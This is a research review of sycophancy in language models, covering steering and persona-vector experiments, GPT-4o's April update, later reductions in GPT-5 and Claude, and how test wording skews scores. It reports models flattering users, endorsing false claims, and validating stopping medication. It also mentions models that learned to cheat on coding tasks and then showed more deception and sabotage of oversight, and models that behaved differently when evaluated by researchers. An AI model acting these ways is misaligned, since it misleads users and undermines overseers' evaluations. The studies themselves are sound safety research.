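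One leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that training on bad advice strengthens a kind of character the model had already learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of the internal features involved and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The misalignment still varies from question to question, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as "broad (yet uneven)" in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*.

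If this explanation is right, training on flattery should have a different result, because flattery suggests a different character. Someone who gives dangerous advice about brakes is reckless or malicious, but someone who overpraises a poem may only be kind or afraid of a quarrel, and would have no particular reason to recommend robbing banks. The worst replies attributed to the April update, such as praise for stopping medication, look more like validation applied to a dangerous subject than like malice.

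Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. They fine-tuned four open models, the largest with 235 billion parameters, on sycophantic answers to questions about topics such as politics and language research. They then gave the models questions from the work on emergent misalignment, tests of whether they would lie about facts, and harmful requests. Measured misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that sycophancy training doesn't readily produce emergent misalignment, but it doesn't refute the 2024 work, because none of the tests gave a model a chance to tamper with its reward. Such questions may also miss narrower effects of more direct gaming. OpenAI's team found no broad misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and sabotage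 of oversight.

Baek and colleagues suspected that models sometimes misbehave in safety tests because they are giving researchers the interesting results they expect. The team first trained models on invented documents stating that language models add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when AI researchers are evaluating them. After further training on sycophantic answers, the models unexpectedly became better at adding these hints for prompts written in a researcher's style and omitting them for ordinary ones. The improvement was statistically significant in three of the four models. Learning to echo people's opinions apparently made the models more sensitive to who was writing. Either a tendency to seek approval or a habit of relying more heavily on any clue in the user's text would explain this.

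## Do different sycophantic behaviors share an internal mechanism?

When training on one task changes behavior on another, something inside the model presumably links the two. Researchers can't identify that link from behavior alone, but they can look for it by examining and altering the model's activations. In the open models tested, exaggerated praise and agreement with false claims are largely separate internally. Other forms of sycophancy overlap more, and none of the experiments rules out an earlier common cause.

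### How to look for a shared mechanism

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its activations for a word or word fragment form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find out how a model represents praise, researchers collect responses with and without praise, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

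$$w=\bar h_{\text{with praise}}-\bar h_{\text{without praise}}.$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in that space. The further an activation $h$ lies along $w$, the more the response resembles those that contain praise. If the model represents praise and agreement in the same way, their directions should be nearly the same. The usual measure of how closely two directions align is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

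A direction that distinguishes two sets of responses may have no influence on what the model writes. The responses with praise might also be longer, for instance, and the direction might track length. Researchers therefore steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it works:

$$h'=h+\alpha w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should increase praise, and a negative one should reduce it. If one mechanism produces both praise and agreement, steering toward praise should also make the model endorse more false claims. Researchers can also delete a direction, by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it, and check which behaviors remain.

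### Praise and agreement

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which compares sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise with genuine agreement, where the model agrees with a user who is right. Without that comparison, a direction that seems to represent endorsing false claims might simply represent agreement in general.

The data consisted of 8,000 arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple statements on topics such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. The researchers independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response contained praise. To confirm that the model knew an answer, they required it to get the question right in at least 80% of 50 neutral attempts. To make sure the praise was excessive, they introduced the user as, for example, a Caltech mathematics professor, who would not deserve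 to be called brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

In Qwen3-30B, the main model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.07, and from layer 30 they became somewhat more similar again. Apparently, the early layers represent only that the response agrees with the user, and later layers distinguish true claims from false ones. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement in all layers, with a similarity below 0.2. Four other open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

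The researchers then steered three of the models. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over all layers. The side effect is the change in whichever of the other two behaviors moved more. An effect counts as selective at a layer if the intended behavior moved at least 3 points and at least three times as much as either of the others.

| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest side effect | Layers with a selective effect |
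|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
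| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

In the two Qwen models, the researchers could change each behavior while hardly affecting the others on average, although the side effects may have been larger at particular layers. The separation was less clear in Llama, where steering toward praise changed one of the two kinds of agreement by an average of 7.89 points, more than steering directly toward sycophantic agreement achieved. But the praise direction also had by far the strongest effect on its own target, so the steering may simply have been strong enough to affect the other behaviors slightly.

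Deleting directions gave similar results. For each behavior, the researchers combined the directions from all nine datasets, removed them from the activations and tried to detect the behaviors in what was left. In the later layers, detection fell to chance only for the behavior whose directions they removed. Steering toward one behavior still worked after they removed the directions for the other two.

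The effects were smaller on harder questions. Qwen3-30B accepted misinformation 49.8% of the time on one set of 2,451 questions, which included one from a user who thought there might be a secret military base under Denver's airport. Steering away from sycophantic agreement reduced this rate by 4.5 points and steering toward it added 2.9, while genuine agreement changed by no more than 0.2 points. In five-turn conversations built around a false assumption, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the user about a quarter of a turn sooner on average, but had no effect on praise.

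The evidence about praise is more artificial than the evidence about agreement. To measure praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged how flattering the adjective was. This is quite different from a chatbot spontaneously opening its reply with a compliment. They acknowledge that neither of their more realistic tests was designed to measure praise, and that their methods can find only the parts of a mechanism that behave like directions.

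They also left out emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. This matters for the April update because the public examples are mostly praise and validation. In their later paper, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that praise openly expresses the same tendency to flatter and affirm users that social sycophancy expresses implicitly. They propose this as a way to classify the behaviors and didn't test it by steering a model. If they're right, praise and validation, the two best-documented changes in GPT-4o, could share a mechanism even though agreement with false claims has a separate one.

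### Why one direction can move several behaviors

The best evidence for a common component comes from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to obtain one. The model answers questions under instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and a second model discards the unclear examples. The vector is the difference in average activations between the two sets of answers. Developers can use it to steer the model, watch for the trait during fine-tuning, and filter training data. If a single vector can do all this for sycophancy, the trait looks like one quantity that training could raise or lower.

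Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from 17 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B taken during pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones could still steer the finished assistant. Pretraining may therefore produce a sycophantic character that a reward signal can strengthen.

But a coarse direction can steer several behaviors even if they are unrelated, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out. Suppose agreement and praise lie along perpendicular directions, and the sycophantic examples average 3 units further along the first and 4 units further along the second than the honest examples. The difference between the averages is a single vector of length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Its cosine similarity is 0.6 with agreement and 0.8 with praise, so steering along it increases both. An instruction to be sycophantic will probably elicit agreement and praise together,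 so the resulting vector should steer both whether or not they share a mechanism. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that different ways of eliciting a trait brought out different facets of it, which makes it harder to treat any one vector as the model's tendency to be sycophantic.

Learning a direction from one behavior and finding that it changes another would be more informative. Yang and colleagues did something close to this with 450 multiple-choice items on politics, philosophy and language research. The two answers to each item differed only in a letter, A or B, so the direction could not reflect compliments or a warm tone. They then used it to steer three models on 20 open-ended prompts from users with plausible but mistaken beliefs. An automated judge's sycophancy score, out of 100, rose from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 3B and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3 8B, but only from 27.2 to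 28.0 in OLMo 3 7B. So in two of the models, siding with a user's politics has something in common with endorsing a user's bad plan. But both are forms of agreement, and we can't tell from the overall score whether the models also praised people more.

The common component may also be broader than sycophancy. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama 3 8B about opposite opinions in separate conversations. The model agreed with users who preferred cats to dogs and with users who preferred the reverse. Buchan computed a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, then steered the model away from agreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. The starting rates were similar, at 93% for the two-sided topics and 96% for the facts. A developer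 who tested only false or debatable claims would have missed the drop on facts and concluded that the steering had successfully treated sycophancy.

In Buchan's experiment, the model's activations differed between sycophantic and factual agreement, but the steering direction affected both. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered them separately, perhaps because they built a separate direction for each. The choice of layer may matter too, since Buchan steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two kinds of agreement almost indistinguishable in the early layers.

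Some of what sycophantic behaviors share may be a general tendency to be swayed by the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven kinds of cue that can lead a model to a wrong answer, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a false record of what the model had just said. The researchers found a direction for each cue in the model's internal representations and tested whether subtracting it restored the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting a cue's own direction corrected 29.2% of the errors that cue had caused, subtracting another cue's direction corrected 21.9% on average, and subtracting a random direction corrected 0.8%. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B were 18.5%, 13.3% and 4.4%. Most of the cues don't express anyone's opinion,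 so the overlap looks more like this general tendency than approval-seeking.

Gupta and colleagues' results also give reason not to rely on geometry alone. Llama's directions for the different cues were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.07, yet one could largely substitute for another. The case for separating praise from agreement is stronger because it also rests on steering. But the overlap varied greatly between models. In Qwen, the directions for four of the cues had similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another, so even a clear result in one model may not hold in another.

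### Three motives with a common direction

Jain and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B play three personas, one who agreed out of warmth, one who agreed to win approval and one who agreed to avoid conflict, and also examined its activations. To isolate the effect of each persona, they subtracted the activations the model produced when playing a balanced, straightforward person in each of the 948 situations. The three personas were hard to tell apart by their replies, but from layer 14 onward a simple classifier could identify them from the activations every time.

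Yet the largest part of the shift away from the straightforward person pointed in nearly the same direction for all three personas, and they differed only in smaller components. The personas also relied on many of the same attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one word to another. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm persona than for the other two, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Representations can therefore be separable even when they share much of the underlying computation.

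The researchers' instructions may have created both the separation and the overlap. The three prompts describe the personas in different words, and the classifier may have distinguished the personas by that wording. Each of the three prompts also describes someone who changes position for social reasons, while the straightforward person's prompt calls for honesty. The common direction might represent only that contrast.

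Jain and colleagues partly addressed this by putting the model under different kinds of pressure without assigning it a persona. A classifier trained on the model's activations at layer 18 identified the kind of sycophancy each situation was meant to elicit with 96.7% accuracy. But the classifier may have recognized the situation itself, such as whether somebody was flattering the model or threatening to take offense. Jain and colleagues accept that the results could reflect regularities in the text rather than motives.

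The activations for the straightforward person were closest to those of the conflict-avoider in 84.7% of cases. The authors infer that training with human feedback leaves models conflict-avoidant by default, rather than approval-seeking. That inference is weak because the model was following an instruction to be straightforward, so this was not its default state, and its replies most often resembled those of the approval-seeker.

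The experiment is more useful as evidence about removing directions. Adding eight of the approval-seeker's directions to the straightforward person's activations reproduced 98% of the change in behavior. Removing the same kind of direction from a persona that was already active had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. The model evidently had other ways to produce the behavior. So a behavior that survives the removal of a direction, as praise and agreement did in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, may still have depended on that direction until something else in the model replaced it.

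### Do agreeable characters agree more?

If sycophancy is part of a character the model plays, changing the character should change how often the model agrees. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 open models descriptions of 275 people, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Playing each person, each model first filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire to produce an agreeableness score, then responded to 4,950 opinions followed by questions such as "Don't you agree?"

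In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B, but only 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B. The other four models did not show the expected relationship. Qwen3 0.6B agreed with everything, whatever the character. The correlation was negative in Gemma 3 1B (−0.20), Yi 6B (−0.29) and GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48), the largest model in the study.

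The positive results are not very surprising, since a model that can follow a description of an accommodating person will probably make that person agree with people. But they show that, in many models, adopting a character can change responses on a wide range of topics at once. The exceptions are evidence against a general rule that agreeable characters are sycophantic. In GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters even tended to be less sycophantic, although it's unclear why.

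Most of the characters were also less sycophantic than the model with no character. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of the opinions as an ordinary assistant, but with only 5% on average when playing the 275 people. In all nine models with a positive correlation, the ordinary assistant agreed more often than the characters did on average. This could mean that post-training had selected a particularly accommodating Assistant, or that a detailed description of a person gives the model something other than the user's opinion to base its answer on. Shah and colleagues did not measure praise or look inside the models, so they can't say whether an agreeable character brings the other forms of sycophancy with it.

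### Agreement has more than one origin

Evidence from successive training stages suggests that even agreement with false claims is more than one behavior. In tests by Yao and colleagues, models already deferred to claims in the prompt before post-training, but their tendency to back down after a bare objection mostly appeared later. The results also make it harder to attribute both behaviors to a wish for approval.

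A claim in the prompt influences models partly just by naming an answer. Every model became more likely to answer B after reading "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't say B is correct. This sentence had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was B. In base models, a claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong had about as much influence as the bare mention.

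The same sentence, "I think the answer is B", had a much greater effect when the user said it after the model had answered. Post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came after their answer. A model's initial certainty usually protected its answer when the sentence came with the question, but in most of the released models it gave little protection when the sentence came afterward. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, whose assistant version kept most of the answers it had been surest of.

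Training stages also affected backing down differently across model families, so no single stage is responsible for it in all of them. Tülu 3 backed down most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference optimization, while OLMo 2 backed down more after each stage.

Findings about base models conflict. Yang and colleagues found that three base models abandoned correct answers after rebuttals 59% to 78% of the time. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly kept its answers in Yao and colleagues' test. But Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated from a simple objection to a detailed argument with citations. A base model may well give way to an argument but not to "Are you sure?", so the claim that post-training creates this behavior is safest when limited to bare objections.

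Gupta and colleagues found that four of five base models almost never changed a correct answer because of a cue in the prompt. This seems to conflict with the finding that base models already defer to claims. However, the user's suggestion was the only cue that left a clear trace in the base models' activations, so these models may have represented the suggestion even though it didn't change their answers.

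In Yang and colleagues' scores, different kinds of sycophancy also moved in opposite directions. Between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, all three model families became 8 to 18 percentage points less likely to give up a correct answer after a rebuttal, while their social sycophancy scores rose by 27 to 35 points. Within social sycophancy, validation of the user's feelings increased sharply, while acceptance of the user's framing was already common in the base models. The comparison is rough because base models often write incoherent answers, but a single rising tendency toward sycophancy would not produce this pattern unless something else kept the models from giving up correct answers.

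### What separate directions leave open

These experiments make a single mechanism very unlikely, at least for praise and factual agreement in the models tested. If one internal quantity determined both, changing agreement by 17 points would also have changed praise substantially, but praise barely changed. A developer therefore can't assume that a fix for one will work on the other.

The two behaviors could still have a common cause. An early layer might represent the character the model is playing, or how much the user seems to want reassurance, and later layers might use that information separately to produce praise and agreement. Steering the later directions one at a time would not affect this shared source. The common cause could also lie in training, where a single reward, or even neutral-looking preference data, might strengthen two unconnected mechanisms.

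To find a common source, researchers would have to strengthen a candidate in the early layers and see whether praise, validation and false agreement all increased, including behaviors they had not used to identify it. They would also need to check that genuine agreement stayed the same, since otherwise they might only have found a tendency to say yes. If the source represented approval in particular, strengthening it should make the model more critical with a user who had asked for blunt criticism. None of the steering experiments described here included such a user.

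No analysis of this kind appears to be public for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Outsiders can't do one through a chat window or an API because neither gives access to the model's activations, but OpenAI has both the access and the tools. In OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, to GPT-4o. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to misaligned characters. Comparing the March version with the April update in the same way could show whether training changed one feature or many. Steering those features could then test which sycophantic behaviors each one controls.

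## When sycophancy was reduced, did all its forms fall together?

If one disposition produces praise, validation and agreement with false claims, weakening it should reduce all three. Developers have reduced sycophancy a good deal since April 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly reported overall scores, which can't show whether the different forms fell together.

### Why the rollback is a poor test

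The rollback would have looked the same whether the update had strengthened one tendency or fifty separate habits. OpenAI gave users back an earlier version of GPT-4o, with the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) it had before the update. Restoring those weights reversed all of the update's effects on the model's behavior at once, even if they were unrelated.

A fix aimed at one form of sycophancy would be more informative. If training a model to stop overpraising people also led it to correct more of their mistakes, praise and agreement would presumably have something in common.

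In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 8 May 2025), Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the company had really fixed ChatGPT. Answering the second question requires a standard for "fixed", and the March version was a poor one because it was already sycophantic. It also requires a test that includes users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.

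Adler also worried, he told Fortune (2025), that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy when it would be obvious. In that case, extravagant compliments would disappear first, and the model might still quietly accept a user's one-sided story almost as often as before.

### What an uneven fall would mean

Such a result would not refute the shared-disposition account. Suppose a model has a single tendency to seek approval, of strength $d$, and each form of sycophancy $i$ depends on it to a different degree:

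$$\text{log-odds of form } i = a_i + b_i d.$$

Here $a_i$ sets how common the behavior would be without the tendency, and $b_i$ is how strongly the tendency affects it. In an invented example, excessive praise and validation of delusions each occur in half of the conversations that invite them, but $b$ is 1 for praise and 0.25 for validation of delusions. If training lowers the tendency $d$ by 2, praise falls to 12% but validation of delusions falls only to 38%. The developer would seem to have fixed one behavior and neglected the other, even though a single tendency drove both.

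An equal drop in all forms of sycophancy would be just as ambiguous, because a developer who penalizes praise, validation and false agreement in training can reduce all three even if they are entirely separate.

Two other results would be more useful. If one form of sycophancy rose while another fell, a change in $d$ alone could not explain it, as long as the tendency increases both. If a form fell without being trained on directly, training must have changed something that also affects that form. That might be a tendency to seek approval, but it could also be a warm character or a general readiness to give in.

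### GPT-5

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training the GPT-5 models. In the GPT-5 system card, it compared them with the most recent GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, its successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

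The two kinds of measurement agree fairly well, so the overall improvement was probably large. But OpenAI did not report a separate score for each form of sycophancy, so the whole improvement could have come from one form. If flattery contributed 0.100 of GPT-4o's 0.145 and everything else contributed 0.045, cutting flattery by 93% would lower the score to 0.052 with no other change. OpenAI also did not say whether the grader in these evaluations differed from the one used in training. If it was the same, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid whatever that grader scored as sycophancy, which is a version of Adler's worry.

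Outside evidence suggests that praise, at least, fell. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to simulate users in 20-turn conversations across 14 risky or exploratory scenarios, and rated the intensity of "overt praise or sycophancy". The average fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5 through the API, and from 1.66 to 0.78 in ChatGPT, according to Klem and Peters (2026) in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*.

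ChatGPT's responses to users in distress apparently needed separate work. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI described emotional dependency and mental distress as related problems that it was still researching and that were hard to measure because they seemed to be rare. In October it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that this reduced responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Training against sycophancy had therefore left plenty to fix in these conversations. But a response can fail a distressed user without being sycophantic, for example by missing the signs of a crisis, and GPT-5 may already have been better than GPT-4o before the October update. So the need for that update doesn't prove that training against sycophancy had no effect on the validation of delusions.

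OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It removed all its older models at the same time, so it was not responding specifically to GPT-4o's sycophancy. According to Surge AI, a company that evaluates models with human raters, some users protested that GPT-4o had been more personable and that GPT-5 was "stiff and robotic". If warmth and sycophancy belonged to a single character, one would expect a model that lost one to lose the other too. However, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and users attached to GPT-4o might have disliked any replacement.

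### Claude's advice on relationships

The best evidence that reducing sycophancy in one area can reduce it in others comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader detected sycophancy in 9% of these, with higher rates in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

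Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those, so they accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. Anthropic therefore chose to train on relationship conversations, even though spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy. In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users find romantic meaning in ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

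Anthropic partly attributes Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pushback, but pushback can't explain much of the difference between subjects. People challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. If pushback has the same effect in every subject, six more conversations with pushback per hundred, each 9 percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. The one-sided stories that Anthropic also mentions may matter more.

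To reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic wrote artificial requests for such advice that included the kinds of pressure Claude had given in to. The model produced two responses to each request, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behavior. Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave each new model part of the conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies, which made it harder for the model to change course. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell across the other subjects.

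If the relationship training caused the wider improvement, sycophancy can't consist only of separate habits that each respond to their own rewards. But Anthropic warns that many things change between generations of a model, and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new data. The training may also have applied beyond relationships from the start, since people describe quarrels with their managers just as one-sidedly as quarrels with their partners. The test could also have exaggerated the improvement if Opus 4.6 wrote some of the sycophantic replies used to select the conversations, because that model's failures would then have been overrepresented.

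The improvement spread across subjects, which is different from spreading across forms of sycophancy. Anthropic's grader assessed whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved, but the company reported a single rate for all of these. One of its examples suggests that praise improved as well, though a single example can't establish a change in the rate. A person who wanted Claude to validate their writing eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence, much as Josh Whiton had asked GPT-4o about his IQ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the writer, while the newer Mythos Preview replied that it didn't have enough information to judge.

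### How the wording of a test changes the score

Researchers usually have to compare different forms of sycophancy using scores from different tests. This is risky because small details of a test can change a score as much as a real reduction in sycophancy would.

In SycEval, the pushback benchmark, models gave way more often when the user objected before the model had answered than when the objection came afterward. On mathematics problems the rates were 61.75% and 56.52%. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Gupta and colleagues who studied misleading cues, noticed that the two objections also differed in content. SycEval's objections come in four strengths, and in the two weakest, only the early objection named an answer for the model to adopt, while the later one amounted to "I think you are wrong".

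The team wrote the missing version, a late objection that named an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of responses that matched the user's assertion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five cases tested, with models giving way less to the early objection. The effect that SycEval attributed to timing came largely from naming an answer.

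Gupta and colleagues also moved the answer-formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 7.8. The two versions of the instruction differed slightly in wording, but the result still suggests that an apparent improvement from an old model to a new one might depend on where the formatting instruction was placed.

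Sampling only a model's most likely answer also distorts the measured rate of sycophancy. A model that gives in to the user 20% of the time on every question would score 0%, because its most likely response is always to keep its original answer. A fix that reduced the true rate from 60% to 40% on every question would appear to reduce it from 100% to 0%.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) measured how often a challenge made a model correct a mistake and how often it made the model abandon a right answer. The balance between the two depended on how much the model could write before answering. A fix that simply made a model stubborn would look successful on a test that counted only abandoned right answers.

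*ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues' benchmark for social sycophancy, is better suited to comparing forms because it scores several behaviors separately. Klem and Peters used four of them: validating the user, softening criticism or guidance, accepting the user's framing, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict. They tested the last by describing the same quarrel from each person's point of view, and counted the model as sycophantic if it told both people they weren't at fault. This is the clearest of the four measures because validation or a gentle tone can be appropriate, whereas the two moral verdicts are inconsistent.

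Researchers tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both through their APIs and on the websites ordinary users see. Models were generally more sycophantic on the websites. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56, enough to raise a rate of 20% to 65%. But DeepSeek cleared both people of blame in 82.3% of quarrels through the API and in only 43% on its website. Someone who tested an old model through its API and a new one on a website could easily mistake this kind of difference for a fix, or miss a fix that had worked. Most published tests use APIs, so their results may not describe what the public encounters.

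Recent tests of whether models resist pushback have had mixed results. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate change, usually at the first objection. Illingworth then tried three false claims and three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. Illingworth tried each combination only once, for a total of 27 conversations, so the results can't establish how often any of the three models gives way.

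The number of objections can also change the result. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, then repeated it after several rounds of pushback. The university said that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study.

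Illingworth also describes a chatbot that praised a poem and then, when told the poem was trash, agreed. A test that measured only praise would count the second answer as an improvement, although the chatbot had merely switched from flattering the poet to agreeing with him.

### Forms that moved in opposite directions

The clearest comparison between forms of sycophancy comes from open models whose developers may not have been trying to reduce it. The table gives the percentage scores Yang and colleagues recorded on their three tests after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training.

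| Model | Abandons correct answers | Sides with user's opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 42.6 | 91.8 → 91.7 | 76.6 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 67.9 | 79.6 → 93.5 | 83.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.7 | 84.8 → 93.5 | 74.5 → 74.0 |

In SmolLM3, the form of sycophancy measured by the first test fell by more than 10 points, while the other two barely changed. This result is ambiguous because the later training may have done more to protect correct answers in mathematics and medicine, the subjects of that test. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests, but by different amounts, which is consistent with either account.

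Tülu 3 is more informative because preference training moved two forms of sycophancy in opposite directions. The model became less likely to abandon a correct answer (from 50.9% to 45.1%) and more likely to side with a user's opinion (from 84.8% to 92.0%). The Tülu 3 preference data also made the model less likely to back down in experiments by Blank and colleagues, so the drop in abandoned answers is probably real. If both behaviors depended only on a single tendency to please, they would have risen or fallen together.

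An uneven improvement like SmolLM3's therefore supports separate behaviors no more than it supports uneven training. Opposite changes like Tülu 3's do suggest that the behaviors are at least partly separate, because training could strengthen one while weakening the other. But a tendency to please might have grown stronger in Tülu 3 and affected its answers about opinions, while the model also became more certain of its facts and so harder to talk out of them. Tülu 3 is only one model, and Yang and colleagues measured its resistance to pushback with SycEval's rebuttals, so the split is worth checking with different wording.

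## Does a wide change in behavior point to one approval-seeking disposition?

A single tendency to seek approval would explain why a chatbot praises hopeless business plans, sides with angry people and congratulates someone on stopping their medication. Separate habits strengthened by the same reward would explain this almost as well. Since evidence supports an explanation only if it was more likely under that explanation than under its rivals, this range of behavior only slightly favors a single tendency.

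### How much breadth can prove

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

Here $D$ is the shared-disposition account, $B$ is the broad-signal account, in which the habits have no common tendency behind them, and $E$ is the observation. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable $E$ is under each account.

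The probabilities in this example are invented. If a shared disposition would produce a wide change in behavior with probability 0.9 and a broad signal would do so with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1.125. Someone who gave each account a 50% chance would, after seeing a wide change, raise the probability of a shared disposition to only about 53%. Someone who started at 10% would end at 11%, and someone who started at 90% would end at 91%. Seeing a wide change barely alters people's initial estimates, which may be one reason they have drawn such different lessons from the same few days.

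More screenshots don't help much either. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would move the undecided person from 50% to 76%. But ten screenshots of different sycophantic replies aren't independent, because both accounts predict more examples once it is clear that the change was broad.

But the 0.8 depends on the assumption that the reward favored agreement in most kinds of conversation. If OpenAI's data showed that users had rewarded agreement in only a few kinds, a broad signal would be a poor explanation of a wide change. If we lowered the probability to 0.2, the same observation would take the undecided person to 82%.

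A different kind of observation could be stronger evidence. Suppose a second observation is ten times as likely under a shared disposition as under a broad signal, even after allowing for the breadth of the change. It would raise the odds of a shared disposition from 1.125:1 to 11.25:1, a probability of about 92%.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that training made the model's character warmer without giving it any aim of winning approval. If all three explanations start with equal probabilities, and each observation is as likely under a warmer character as under a shared disposition, the broad-signal account falls to about 4% and the other two are tied at 48%. Under these assumptions, the observations don't help distinguish a shared disposition from a warmer character.

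### Observations that could separate the explanations

Four kinds of observation would be more informative than breadth. The entries in the table are rough judgments of how likely each would be.

| Observation | Shared disposition | Separate habits | Warm character |
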